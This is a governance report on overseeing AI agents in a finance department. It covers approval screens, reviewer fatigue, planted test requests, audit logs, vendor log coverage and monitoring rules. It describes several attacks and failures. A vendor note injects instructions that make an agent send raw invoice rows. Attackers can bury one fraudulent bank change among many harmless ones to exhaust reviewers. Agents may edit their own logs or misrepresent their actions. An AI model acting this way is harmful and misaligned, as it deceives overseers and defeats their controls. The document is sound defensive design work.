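This design follows four principles from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). An approval request should repeat the user's original restriction word for word, show the exact action that will run, state its combined effect in one sentence, and link each claim to the evidence. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look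 acceptable, so the reviewer can see the problem only if the request shows that the file contains the raw rows and that the user allowed only totals to be sent.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
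|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than a clerk would see at work, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Even with the best design, they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

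The facts in an approval request should come from the accounting system and the mail server, because an agent misled by a hostile email might write "supplier confirmed by phone". Hossain and colleagues take them from a separate recorder that never relies on the agent's account of what it did. Their system also ties the approval to the details the reviewer saw, so if the agent changes the account number afterwards, it needs a new approval.

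IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, make the risk clear and avoid long logs and raw data. But a request that is easier to read may not lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors in the usual long list of steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. A company that redesigns its approval screen should measure which errors clerks catch, as well as whether they like the new screen.

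### Approving an action, a plan or a batch

A clerk can approve an agent's work in several ways, and Tarnbrook needs more than one of them.

| Form of approval | When it fits | Main weakness | Example at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action separately | A few serious actions that have little to do with each other | Attention falls as requests increase | New bank details |
| A plan, before work starts | A long task whose steps depend on each other | The agent may depart from the plan | Clearing a backlog of 600 old invoices |
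| A batch of finished work | Many similar actions that can wait a few hours | One bad item is easy to miss among good ones | The daily payment run |
| Two people | Rare actions that could cause a very large loss | The second person may rely on the first | New bank details for a supplier owed more than €50,000 |
| Review afterwards, within an undo period | Actions that someone can fully reverse | It fails if nobody looks in time | Invoice numbers and dates |

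People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Part of the gap may exist because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one. IMDA suggests letting the person edit the plan, which is more useful than only approving or rejecting it.

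Approving a plan is risky if nothing makes the agent follow it. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced developers who assume an agent will follow its plan. Tarnbrook could have the connector accept only the invoices and amounts in the approved plan and hold everything else.

For batches, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all of its changes together. In a list of 370 payments, any payment to an account that changed in the past 30 days should also appear at the top, which would make a payment to a fraudster's account much easier for the person releasing the run to spot.

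If two people approve an action, each should decide before seeing the other's answer, because people are more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own view. The six agencies propose a variant that saves human time, in which several agents must agree on actions with moderate stakes and a person must also approve those with high stakes. However, agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

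Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits actions that are easy to undo. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can edit files inside a project without a check, because developers can review the edits in their version history. When an action would be hard to undo, a company can delay its effect. Tarnbrook could accept a supplier's new bank account but wait two working days before paying into it, and notify the supplier's existing contact in the meantime. A supplier that had changed its account would hardly notice the delay, and a supplier being impersonated would have two days to object.

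The company has to decide how long an approval lasts. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's cases, an approval to edit files lapses at the end of the session, while an approval for a particular command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can still prompt the user again if a later command resembles an approved one but contains something suspicious. Tarnbrook should require a separate approval for each change to bank details.

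### How well people review requests

Claude Code's ordinary mode asks for permission before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's first article on auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the August article reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since a careful reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

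Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its auto mode, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. But even if people blocked three times as many dangerous commands when their own work was at risk, they would still approve more than half.

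The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither can mislead it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

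A similar classifier would probably be better than a clerk at noticing that Tarnbrook's agent was trying to email a list of bank accounts to an outsider. It would help much less with supplier 1182. Updating supplier records is part of the job the clerk gave the agent, and nothing in her messages or the tool calls shows whether the supplier has really changed banks, though she can find out by phone.

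Yan's study is closer to Tarnbrook's situation because its 113 participants had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

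The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the group that wrote them blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions. Its share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed every action, and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked.

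Approving every action therefore worked best in Yan's study, which seems to contradict Anthropic's results, probably because 18 requests aren't enough to wear anyone out. Even then, judging by the figures, people asked to approve each action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. The more useful lesson for a company is that setting an action to "ask" may eventually allow it. Tarnbrook gave its agent no right to create suppliers. Had it chosen "ask" instead, a clerk who got the question often enough would probably have said yes at some point.

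Automation bias makes errors more likely even when there are few requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a request should therefore take no more work than approving it. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. Tarnbrook requires one only for approvals, because a clerk in a hurry would otherwise approve to avoid typing.

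None of this research observed accounts clerks at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that much of the other literature is conceptual. The percentages may not hold in an accounts department, so a company has good reason to test its own reviewers.

### When more requests make oversight worse

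If reviewers run out of attention, adding checkpoints can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to find the point at which this happens. He labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden, deliberately including many difficult cases. Fixed rules and an AI model together gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

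The reviewer was a formula that caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called its capacity. Beyond that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% through. With capacities of 10 and 50, the safest policies sent 64% and 72% of the actions to the reviewer.

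These results come from a simulation on scored data. Turan acknowledges that it assumes reviewers tire and so can't show that they do. It shows that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, sending them everything is worse than sending them a well-chosen part. Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence that people's performance declines, but its testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out making no mistakes.

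Under the formula, a Tarnbrook clerk with a capacity of 25 would be 80% reliable on her 35th request of the day. If she had to approve all 800 changes, her reliability would fall to 20% at the 65th, and she would review more than 700 changes at that level. A real clerk's capacity could be very different, but it seems sensible to put the five bank changes at the top of the queue each morning and to divide the payments between two clerks.

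Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. Under a cautious policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that sent only 26%, it never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions. Tarnbrook is open to this kind of attack because outsiders write the emails that lead to requests. Someone could send 60 plausible changes of bank details before the fraudulent one. If the agent proposes more than ten changes in a day, twice the usual number, it should stop proposing them and alert the finance systems manager.

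### Testing the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, including its timing and the ways it can fail. A company could start with data it already has. IMDA recommends tracking two measures:

- The override rate is the share of requests that a reviewer rejects or changes. A very low rate may mean that she accepts everything.
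- The response time is how long she takes to decide. Very short times may point to fatigue or excessive trust.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether a reviewer opens more of the evidence as the stakes rise.

All of these measures are ambiguous. A clerk who rejects one request in 200 may be careless, or the agent may be very good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, notes that a careful approval and a rubber stamp look identical in records that contain only accept and reject decisions. Response times are more informative when a proper check takes some minimum time. If the check requires phoning a supplier, an approval after 20 seconds is a warning sign, even if the decision was correct.

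#### Planted bad requests

The most direct test is to add requests that a careful reviewer should reject and count how many are rejected. Mitchell and colleagues call these added requests "canaries". At Tarnbrook, the financial controller prepares them, because he monitors the agent's overall behaviour and doesn't approve individual actions. He mixes 20 into a month's 700 real requests. Some are requests from unfamiliar email addresses to change bank details, and others are payments that don't match the purchase order. The clerks know that he runs these tests, but not when.

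The tests must be harmless. If a clerk accepts a planted request, the connector discards the change before it reaches the accounting system. If she rejects it or chooses to call the supplier, the screen shows that it was a test, so the supplier doesn't get a needless call.

Suppose the clerks catch 14 of the 20, or 70%. Twenty tests are too few to estimate their true rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. At a true rate of 46%, the clerks would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or more, and at 88% they would have about the same chance of catching 14 or fewer. Any rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result, so Tarnbrook can't tell whether its clerks miss one bad request in eight or more than half.

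More tests narrow the range. If the clerks caught 70 out of 100, the interval would be about 60% to 79%. At 20 tests a month, 100 tests take five months, and the clerks may change in the meantime. A rise from 14 caught one month to 17 the next could easily be luck, so a company should be slow to treat it as an improvement.

The kind of request the clerks missed often matters more than the miss rate. If all six were invoices that Tarnbrook had already paid, the accounting system can block duplicates, so no clerk needs to look for them. If they were bank changes that a clerk accepted without calling, the problem is the procedure or the time she has for it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed tests should trigger a break, a change of task or new training.

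The rate also helps deployers decide where a second reviewer is worthwhile. If each of two clerks misses 30% of bad requests and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. Their errors probably aren't independent, since a forgery that convinces one clerk is likely to convince the other. The true figure would be between 9% and 30%.

#### Risks of measuring people

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever the company measures. If Tarnbrook rewarded a high override rate, clerks would reject good invoices, and if it rewarded long response times, they would leave requests open without reviewing them. Tarnbrook should tell staff what it collects and keep the results out of pay and promotion decisions. An AI tool that scored the clerks could be a high-risk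 system under the AI Act.

A clerk who only approves an agent's work may forget what a normal invoice looks like, and testing won't prevent that. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks and enforced breaks. Tarnbrook could have each clerk process ten invoices by hand every week. X0PA, a recruitment software company among IMDA's cases, trains its users in the particular ways its agents fail, such as misreading unconventional careers, which is likely to be more useful to a recruiter than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

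### Someone to blame

A harder objection is that a checkpoint may protect the company more than it prevents harm. Suppose a clerk approves a forged request to change bank details late on a busy afternoon, and €40,000 is stolen. The record shows her name and the time, so the software firm and the managers who chose the agent and set the workload can all point out that a person approved the change. On this view, her main function was to take the blame for something she had little chance of preventing.

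Mitchell and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this objection. They argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it well, and that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight needs. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

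One reply to this objection is to send reviewers fewer and better requests. A clerk who gets 35 requests a day, each showing where it came from and what it would do, can review them far more effectively than one who gets 800 prompts that name only a tool. The objection still applies to the actions that no longer wait for her approval, because they can go wrong too. The head of accounts payable, who is the agent's business owner, should therefore accept the risk of those actions in writing, so that nobody later asks the clerk why she didn't notice them. The company should decide how often to sample them afterwards as part of its monitoring.

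Another reply is to give reviewers real authority, which Article 14 of the AI Act will require for high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent. The clerk must be able to reject a request without permission, hold a payment past its due date and pause the agent. Mitchell and colleagues add that she must be competent to do the job and have incentives to do it well. A target of 40 approvals an hour would defeat all of this. Deployers can easily check whether the authority is real. If no clerk has ever paused the agent, or if the last one who did had to explain herself to a director, clerks probably lack that authority in practice.

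The organisation also has to keep responsibility for the outcome, and the six agencies want it to assign responsibility for errors clearly in advance. Once Tarnbrook knows from testing its clerks that they miss about three bad requests in ten, a missed forgery is a result the company expected and chose to accept. It can add a second reviewer, delay payments to new accounts or take the loss, but it can't reasonably blame one clerk for the miss.

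People who never face consequences might grow careless. Tarnbrook can address this by separating mistakes from misconduct. The company bears the cost when a clerk calls the number on file and is fooled by a convincing impostor, but it can hold her responsible if she falsifies a record by entering the name of someone she never called.

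## Recording what agents do across systems

To tell a clerk's honest mistake from a falsified record, Tarnbrook needs evidence that didn't come from the clerk or the agent. The email system, the accounting system, the bank and the agent's vendor each hold part of that evidence, so the company has to be able to combine it.

### What one record should hold

Suppose the clerk accepted the request from the last section to change supplier 1182's bank account. A useful log entry for the agent's proposal, a single tool call, would look like this.

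| Field | Entry for the proposal |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, with its product version and model version |
| User it acted for | The clerk who started the morning's run |
| Triggering request | "Process this morning's invoices" |
| Content retrieved | The email received at 08:14, by message number; supplier record 1182 |
| Tool and inputs | Propose bank account: supplier 1182, old account ending 4471, new account ending 9026 |
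| Result | Proposal 311 filed |
| Permission relied on | The agent's right to propose bank details and the clerk's right to edit suppliers, as they stood at that moment |
| Approval | Accepted at 09:05 by a second clerk, with the request as she saw it |
| Time | 10 November 2026, 08:21:07 |
| Task identifier | 1110-0037, the same on every step that began with this email |

The permission and approval fields are easy to leave out because the call works without them. A log that records only successful actions is also poor evidence that controls work. In *CAGE-1*, a proposed framework for evaluating company agents, Sure (2026) points out that logs can prove what happened without proving that a control held. Approvals on 100 bank changes don't prove that the accounting system would have blocked the next change without one. Sure proposes recording every attempt, including refused ones, with the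 authority that existed at the time, the rule that passed or failed, and the outcome. The company then replays the same attempt under changed conditions to see whether the outcome changes as it should. Tarnbrook could file the result each time its finance systems manager tries a forbidden action in the test copy of the accounting system.

### Tracing one wrong payment

On 1 December, supplier 1182 phones to ask why three invoices worth €3,780 are unpaid. Tarnbrook's accounts show them as paid on 10 November. The internal auditor starts with the payments and works backwards.

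| Record | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Bank statement | €3,780 went to a Lithuanian account ending 9026, as part of that day's payment run |
| Payment log | An employee in finance released the run at 15:30. It contained three drafts for supplier 1182 |
| Accounting log | The invoice agent created the drafts. All three match genuine invoices and purchase orders. The run took the account number from the supplier's record |
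| History of the supplier's record | The account number changed at 09:05, when a clerk accepted proposal 311. She entered a contact's name and a call at 08:58 |
| Agent log | The agent filed the proposal after reading an email that arrived at 08:14 |
| Mail log | The sender's address had never written to Tarnbrook before |
| Phone log | The clerk did make a call at 08:58, but to the number in the email's signature, not the number on file |

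The phone log shows that the clerk did make the call, but she rang the fraudster, and he confirmed the change. Tarnbrook can make that mistake less likely by showing the number on file in the approval request, so that nobody has to look for one.

The link between the drafts and the bank change is the weakest part of the trail. The agent handled each invoice as a separate task, so the task identifiers on the three drafts don't lead to the email that prompted the account change. The auditor found the connection only because the accounting system keeps a history of each supplier's record. If it kept only the current value, he would have seen three payments that matched the account on file. Each draft should also record which version of the supplier's record the agent used.

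### Where the trail breaks

If the agent had used the second clerk's login, the accounting log would show her proposing the new account and then accepting it, which looks like fraud by an employee. Shared connections cause a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents used in the messaging service Slack generally rely on a shared connection or one that the agent's builder set up, because Slack can't pause a run while each user logs in. A connected system may then record the shared account instead of the person who made the request. An auditor has to match that entry with OpenAI's log of the run to identify the person.

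Even the vendor's log may not show who started a session. When one of Anthropic's agents owns a cloud session, the session's user field is empty, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. A separate field gives the person who started it, but this can also be empty for sessions that began in Slack. Each run of a scheduled task appears as a new session, and no field gives the task's name or schedule, so a deployer with several nightly tasks would have to work out from the session's content which one ran.

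The audit trail also breaks when each system uses its own numbers. The mail server has a message number, the accounting system a proposal number and the bank a transfer reference. Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match entries by time. Tarnbrook's agent makes a tool call every 12 seconds on average over an eight-hour day, so if two systems' clocks can differ by up to a minute either way, about ten calls could match one entry. The host application should create a task identifier, and each connector should write it into a reference field in the connected system. If there is no spare field, the connector can keep a list that pairs the task identifier with the system's own number.

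Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how Cowork, the company's agent for office work, gives the same identifier to every event that follows from one user prompt, including tool calls and the user's approvals. Cowork attaches the identifier to the events it reports, so an accounting system's own log won't contain it unless someone sets that up.

Linked records can also show patterns that aren't visible in single entries. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of an agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes it. Each call may be permitted, but the sequence looks like theft. A commenter replied that the company should first ask why one agent had all three access rights. Both points are valid, and the commenter's question is easier to answer if the register gives a reason for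 each access right.

When one agent hands work to another, it has to pass on the identifier too. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a mistaken payment made by a chain of agents, one planning, one retrieving information and one carrying out the steps. Each keeps only a partial log, so nobody can tell which one caused the error. Tarnbrook would have the same problem if it split its invoice agent in two to keep hostile emails away from payments. The payment program's log would show a correctly completed form, and the hostile email would appear only in the reading agent's log. Each log entry therefore needs two identifiers, one for the whole task and one for the step that called it. The agencies also want a record of every delegation between agents, with an expiry time.

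### Why agent logs are so long, and what to keep

A model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the host sends it the instructions and the history so far each time. A log of every model input therefore stores the same text repeatedly. If the invoice agent's instructions and tool list take up 20,000 characters and each of its six tool calls adds 5,000, the model runs seven times per invoice and its input grows from 20,000 to 50,000 characters. The inputs total 245,000 characters per invoice, or 98 million a day for 400 invoices. At 1,500 characters a minute, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to read one day's log.

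Storing each piece once shrinks the log to about an eighth of that size. The instructions rarely change, so one copy per version is enough. The remaining 30,000 characters per invoice add up to 12 million characters a day. The agencies also recommend storage methods that reduce volume without losing critical information, and tool results in a form people can read. Tarnbrook could divide the material as follows.

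| Material | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Calls that change something, and refused calls | Everything, including the old and new values |
| Approval requests | The request exactly as the clerk saw it, with her decision |
| Emails and files that led to a change in bank details | A full copy |
| Other records that the agent read | Number, version and time |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | One copy of each version |
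| Complete model inputs | Everything for 30 days, for investigating recent faults |

The fourth row carries some risk, because a reference is useless once someone deletes or edits the original. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Tarnbrook can use it to prove that a document is not the one the agent read, but not to recover the original. If the accounts inbox deletes old emails after 90 days, Tarnbrook has to copy the important ones before then.

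### Keeping agents away from their own records

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence of its mistakes, either on an attacker's instructions or during routine cleanup. The six agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it. The connectors and connected systems should write the log entries, since they receive the actual call rather than the agent's description of it. The agencies also suggest using several independent monitoring systems, which can check an agent's reports against the system logs.

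Staff also need limits on their control over logging. At Tarnbrook, the finance systems manager changes the agent's settings, so he should be able to read the log but not edit it. Microsoft lets administrators of Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, switch off audit logging for the whole organisation. An organisation should know who can do this and alert someone else when it happens.

Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source logging tool, recommends a hash chain, in which each log entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501, and a simple program can find the break. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change, so Tarnbrook should send the latest one to its internal auditor each evening. The chain can reveal changes to existing entries, but not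 entries that were false when the system wrote them or calls that were never logged.

### What a model's explanation can prove

Many agents explain in text what they are about to do, which helps an investigator find the relevant email or the point where the agent misread an amount. The investigator can also check this text against the log. If the agent writes that an invoice matches the purchase order, but the log contains no call that read the purchase order, something is wrong. The six agencies recommend looking for such mismatches between stated intentions and observed behaviour.

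An agent's explanation of its action doesn't prove why it acted. The model generates the explanation as it generates all its text, with no guarantee that it describes the computation that produced the action. The explanation can be plausible and still leave out what mattered. A hostile email can also influence it, and the agencies warn that agents sometimes misrepresent what they have done.

The difference matters most for Tarnbrook's recruitment agent. Suppose it ranks an applicant thirtieth, giving "limited recent experience" as the reason, and she suspects that a career break counted against her. Tarnbrook can test this by running the same application with and without the break, leaving everything else unchanged. It should run each version perhaps 20 times, because identical inputs can produce different outputs. If her rank is clearly higher without the break, the break affected the ranking,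 whatever reason the agent gave. The test requires the original application, the job criteria, the instructions and the model version. The vendor must also still offer that model, so it is best to run the test soon after a complaint.

Deployers often can't see the model's reasoning anyway. Anthropic's session transcripts never include the model's thinking, only its replies and tool calls.

### What the main products record

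Vendors' logs differ in what they contain, how long they are kept and which sessions they miss. Vendors document these gaps, but often several pages away from the description of the feature.

Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* describes a log of events such as sign-ins, new chats and administrators' changes, which the company keeps for six years. The log distinguishes actions by signed-in users from those made with a key, by a directory service or by Anthropic itself. Session transcripts separately record the prompts, replies and tool calls. Anthropic's *Compliance API* compares the feed and the transcripts with the live event stream from Cowork, which customers collect on their own equipment, and with a simple spreadsheet export that contains no chat content.

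OpenAI's log for its workspace agents covers runs, calls to connected applications, and changes to the agent's memory and triggers, such as its schedule. It arrives as files that nobody can alter, usually within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the service keeps the files for 30 days, and customers who need them longer must download them continuously. OpenAI's *Governance* covers Codex, the company's coding agent.

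Microsoft records which files and emails its Copilot assistants used, whether they read or changed them, and any policy that blocked an attempt. The entries also include the agent's name, its version and the model, and can flag a suspected prompt injection. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents from several suppliers, stores activity data separately.

| Log | How long the vendor keeps it | What the vendor says is missing |
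|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, session transcripts on users' machines | 6 years by default | Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, through a Console API key, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds; the content of images and PDFs; anything on the device that never reached Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Cowork event stream | As long as the customer chooses | Text of prompts and replies, unless the customer turns it on |
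| OpenAI, compliance logs | 30 days | Workspaces on plans other than Enterprise and Edu |
| OpenAI, Codex logs | Up to 30 days | Use through an API key |
| Microsoft, Copilot audit log | 180 days by default | Non-Microsoft AI applications, unless the customer pays for them by use |
| Microsoft, Agent 365 activity data | 30 days | Everything before the licence or trial began; whatever the developer of an outside agent chose not to send |

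Some of these gaps would matter a great deal to Tarnbrook. Its supplier invoices mostly arrive as PDFs, which Anthropic's transcripts replace with a short placeholder. The transcripts also shorten long tool results to 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more. Microsoft says its activity data for Copilot Studio agents leaves out sessions in which the user hasn't logged in. It also leaves out agents with names longer than 42 characters, so an administrator could lose an agent's records by giving it a longer name.

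Microsoft's pages differ on whether the audit log contains the text of conversations. The Agent 365 page says that the log captures prompts and responses. The Copilot Studio page says that it holds only an identifier for the conversation, and that a separate tool tries to retrieve the text. Both may be accurate for different products. A deployer can find out most quickly by giving the agent a known task and looking for each step in the log.

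Coverage also changes. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that the transcripts would include two products they had previously missed, so a company that checked before then would have an outdated picture. A deployer can ask the same questions of any other vendor, whether it is Google or the small firm that supplies Tarnbrook's invoice agent:

- Does the log name both the agent and the person it acted for?
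- Does it contain the inputs and results of each tool call, and at what length does it cut them off?
- Which ways of using the product leave no record?
- How long does the vendor keep the log, and can the customer export it automatically?
- Can the customer add its own task identifier?

### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

If supplier 1182 had asked about its money in January, a 30-day log would no longer have contained the agent's steps. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems will also exceed most of these defaults. Even 180 days is one to four days short of six months, depending on the time of year. A deployer using a vendor's default for its recruitment agent will therefore have to extend the retention period or export the logs.

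Keeping everything for six years, however, increases the amount of sensitive data that could be stolen. Anthropic warns that its transcripts can contain unmasked passwords and personal data. The recruitment agent's log would accumulate details of 300 applicants a month, or 21,600 over six years, most of whom Tarnbrook never employed. A single theft could expose them all.

Tarnbrook could keep the short entries for payments and bank changes as long as the accounting records they explain, and delete the full text of prompts and emails after six months unless an investigation needs it. Deleting text would break a hash chain that contained it, so the chain should hold only fingerprints, with the text in a separate store that the company can clear.

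Logs also reveal a lot about staff. Cowork's event stream shows whether a user approved or rejected each action, and always includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, even when the customer has turned off logging of prompt text. OpenAI lets users lock a chat with a PIN, but the messages still appear in the compliance logs. An employee who asks about an illness in a locked chat may well believe her employer can't read the messages. Tarnbrook should tell staff what it records before they start using an agent.

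The deployer should also restrict who can read the full text of each task. Most reviews need only the short entries, so the internal auditor could open a task's full text after recording why he needs it. Some vendors log this access too. Anthropic's activity feed records each request for compliance data and the key used to make it. If several people share that key, the record won't show which of them made the request.

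### Common formats and the NIST identity project

A company with agents from several vendors has to combine logs in different formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for collecting data about running software, is becoming the usual way to do this. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* describes the framework's central idea, the trace, which connects the model calls and tool uses of one agent session. A trace consists of spans, one for each step. Each span normally carries the identifiers of the trace and of the step that started it, so a company can link a sub-agent's work to the original request.

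OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming details of AI activity, so that "model" or "tool" means the same in every vendor's data. Copilot Studio follows them, Microsoft built Agent 365's monitoring on OpenTelemetry, and Anthropic and GitHub export data in its format. Microsoft warns that features still in development may change. Products that share the format can still send different content. Cowork's stream contains no prompt text by default, while another product may send everything. A trace ends at any system that doesn't pass the identifier on, which may include an old accounting system.

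Tracing shows which steps belong together, but it relies on each agent having a trustworthy identity. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and has published a concept paper. The project concerns how an organisation can identify the system that is acting and define what it may do. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked the public for information on agent security in January 2026.

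NIST publishes concept papers early in its process, long before there is a standard that a vendor could certify its product against. European work may be no further along. Sirkkavaara thinks the standards in preparation still concentrate on models and not on individual actions, though he invited corrections. A deployer that signs a contract now can't require conformity with an agent identity standard, but it can list the ten fields in the contract, require an export in OpenTelemetry format, and check both with a test task before it pays.

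## Monitoring agents and auditing them by sample

Tarnbrook's invoice agent adds 2,400 tool calls to the log every day, far more than anyone will read. The company can still monitor the agent with automatic alerts while it runs, have a person regularly review a sample of its finished work, and periodically audit whether the controls are operating. These checks resemble the real-time, systemic and compliance oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

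| Activity | When | Who at Tarnbrook | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | While the agent runs | Finance systems manager and financial controller respond | Catching rare, harmful actions in time to stop them |
| Sample review | Every month | Financial controller | Estimating how often ordinary work is wrong |
| Control audit | Once a year, and after a serious incident | Internal auditor | Finding controls that exist on paper but don't work |

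### Rules, unusual behaviour and a second model

A fixed rule raises an alert under a set condition, such as a call to a tool that isn't in the register. Rules are inexpensive and easy to explain, but some work much better than others. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stopped an agent from answering when certain rules applied. One rule applied after the second tool error, and 85% of the answers it held back were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall. Another applied when an answer contained a number that no tool had returned. Only 24% of those answers were wrong, so stopping tasks at random would have worked better. The rule did poorly partly because it also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

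A rule at Tarnbrook requiring the payment amount to appear in the invoice could fail in the same way, because some suppliers write €1,260 as "1.260,00". The finance systems manager should run each new rule on a month of past invoices before relying on it.

Unusual-behaviour detection compares an agent with its own past. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests watching for sudden increases in errors or messages between agents, unexpected costs (which can reveal an agent stuck in a loop of retries) and a growing share of tasks that need a person. The hard part is setting the threshold for an alert. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) mostly flags anything more than two standard deviations from the average in the worrying direction. If a measurement follows a normal distribution, this rule flags about 2.3% of cases even when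 nothing is wrong, or about nine of Tarnbrook's 400 daily invoices for each thing it measures. Tarnbrook's existing limit of ten proposed bank changes a day raises far fewer false alarms. If changes arrive independently and average five a day, the agent will exceed the limit by chance on about one working day in 73.

This kind of monitor treats a fault that has been there from the start as normal. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of the documents that an early-stage audit agent processed over 220 runs, and their monitors could not tell those documents from clean ones. A separate check of how the agent's stages fitted together found a fault that was present in every run. A single forged bank change doesn't stand out either, because the agent proposes about five bank changes a day.

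Two agents can cause a failure together even when both behave as usual. For example, a supplier's agent might resend an unpaid invoice under a new number, and Tarnbrook's agent might prepare a second payment for it. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that no single organisation's controls can cover every such failure. Tarnbrook can at least check for two invoices against the same purchase order.

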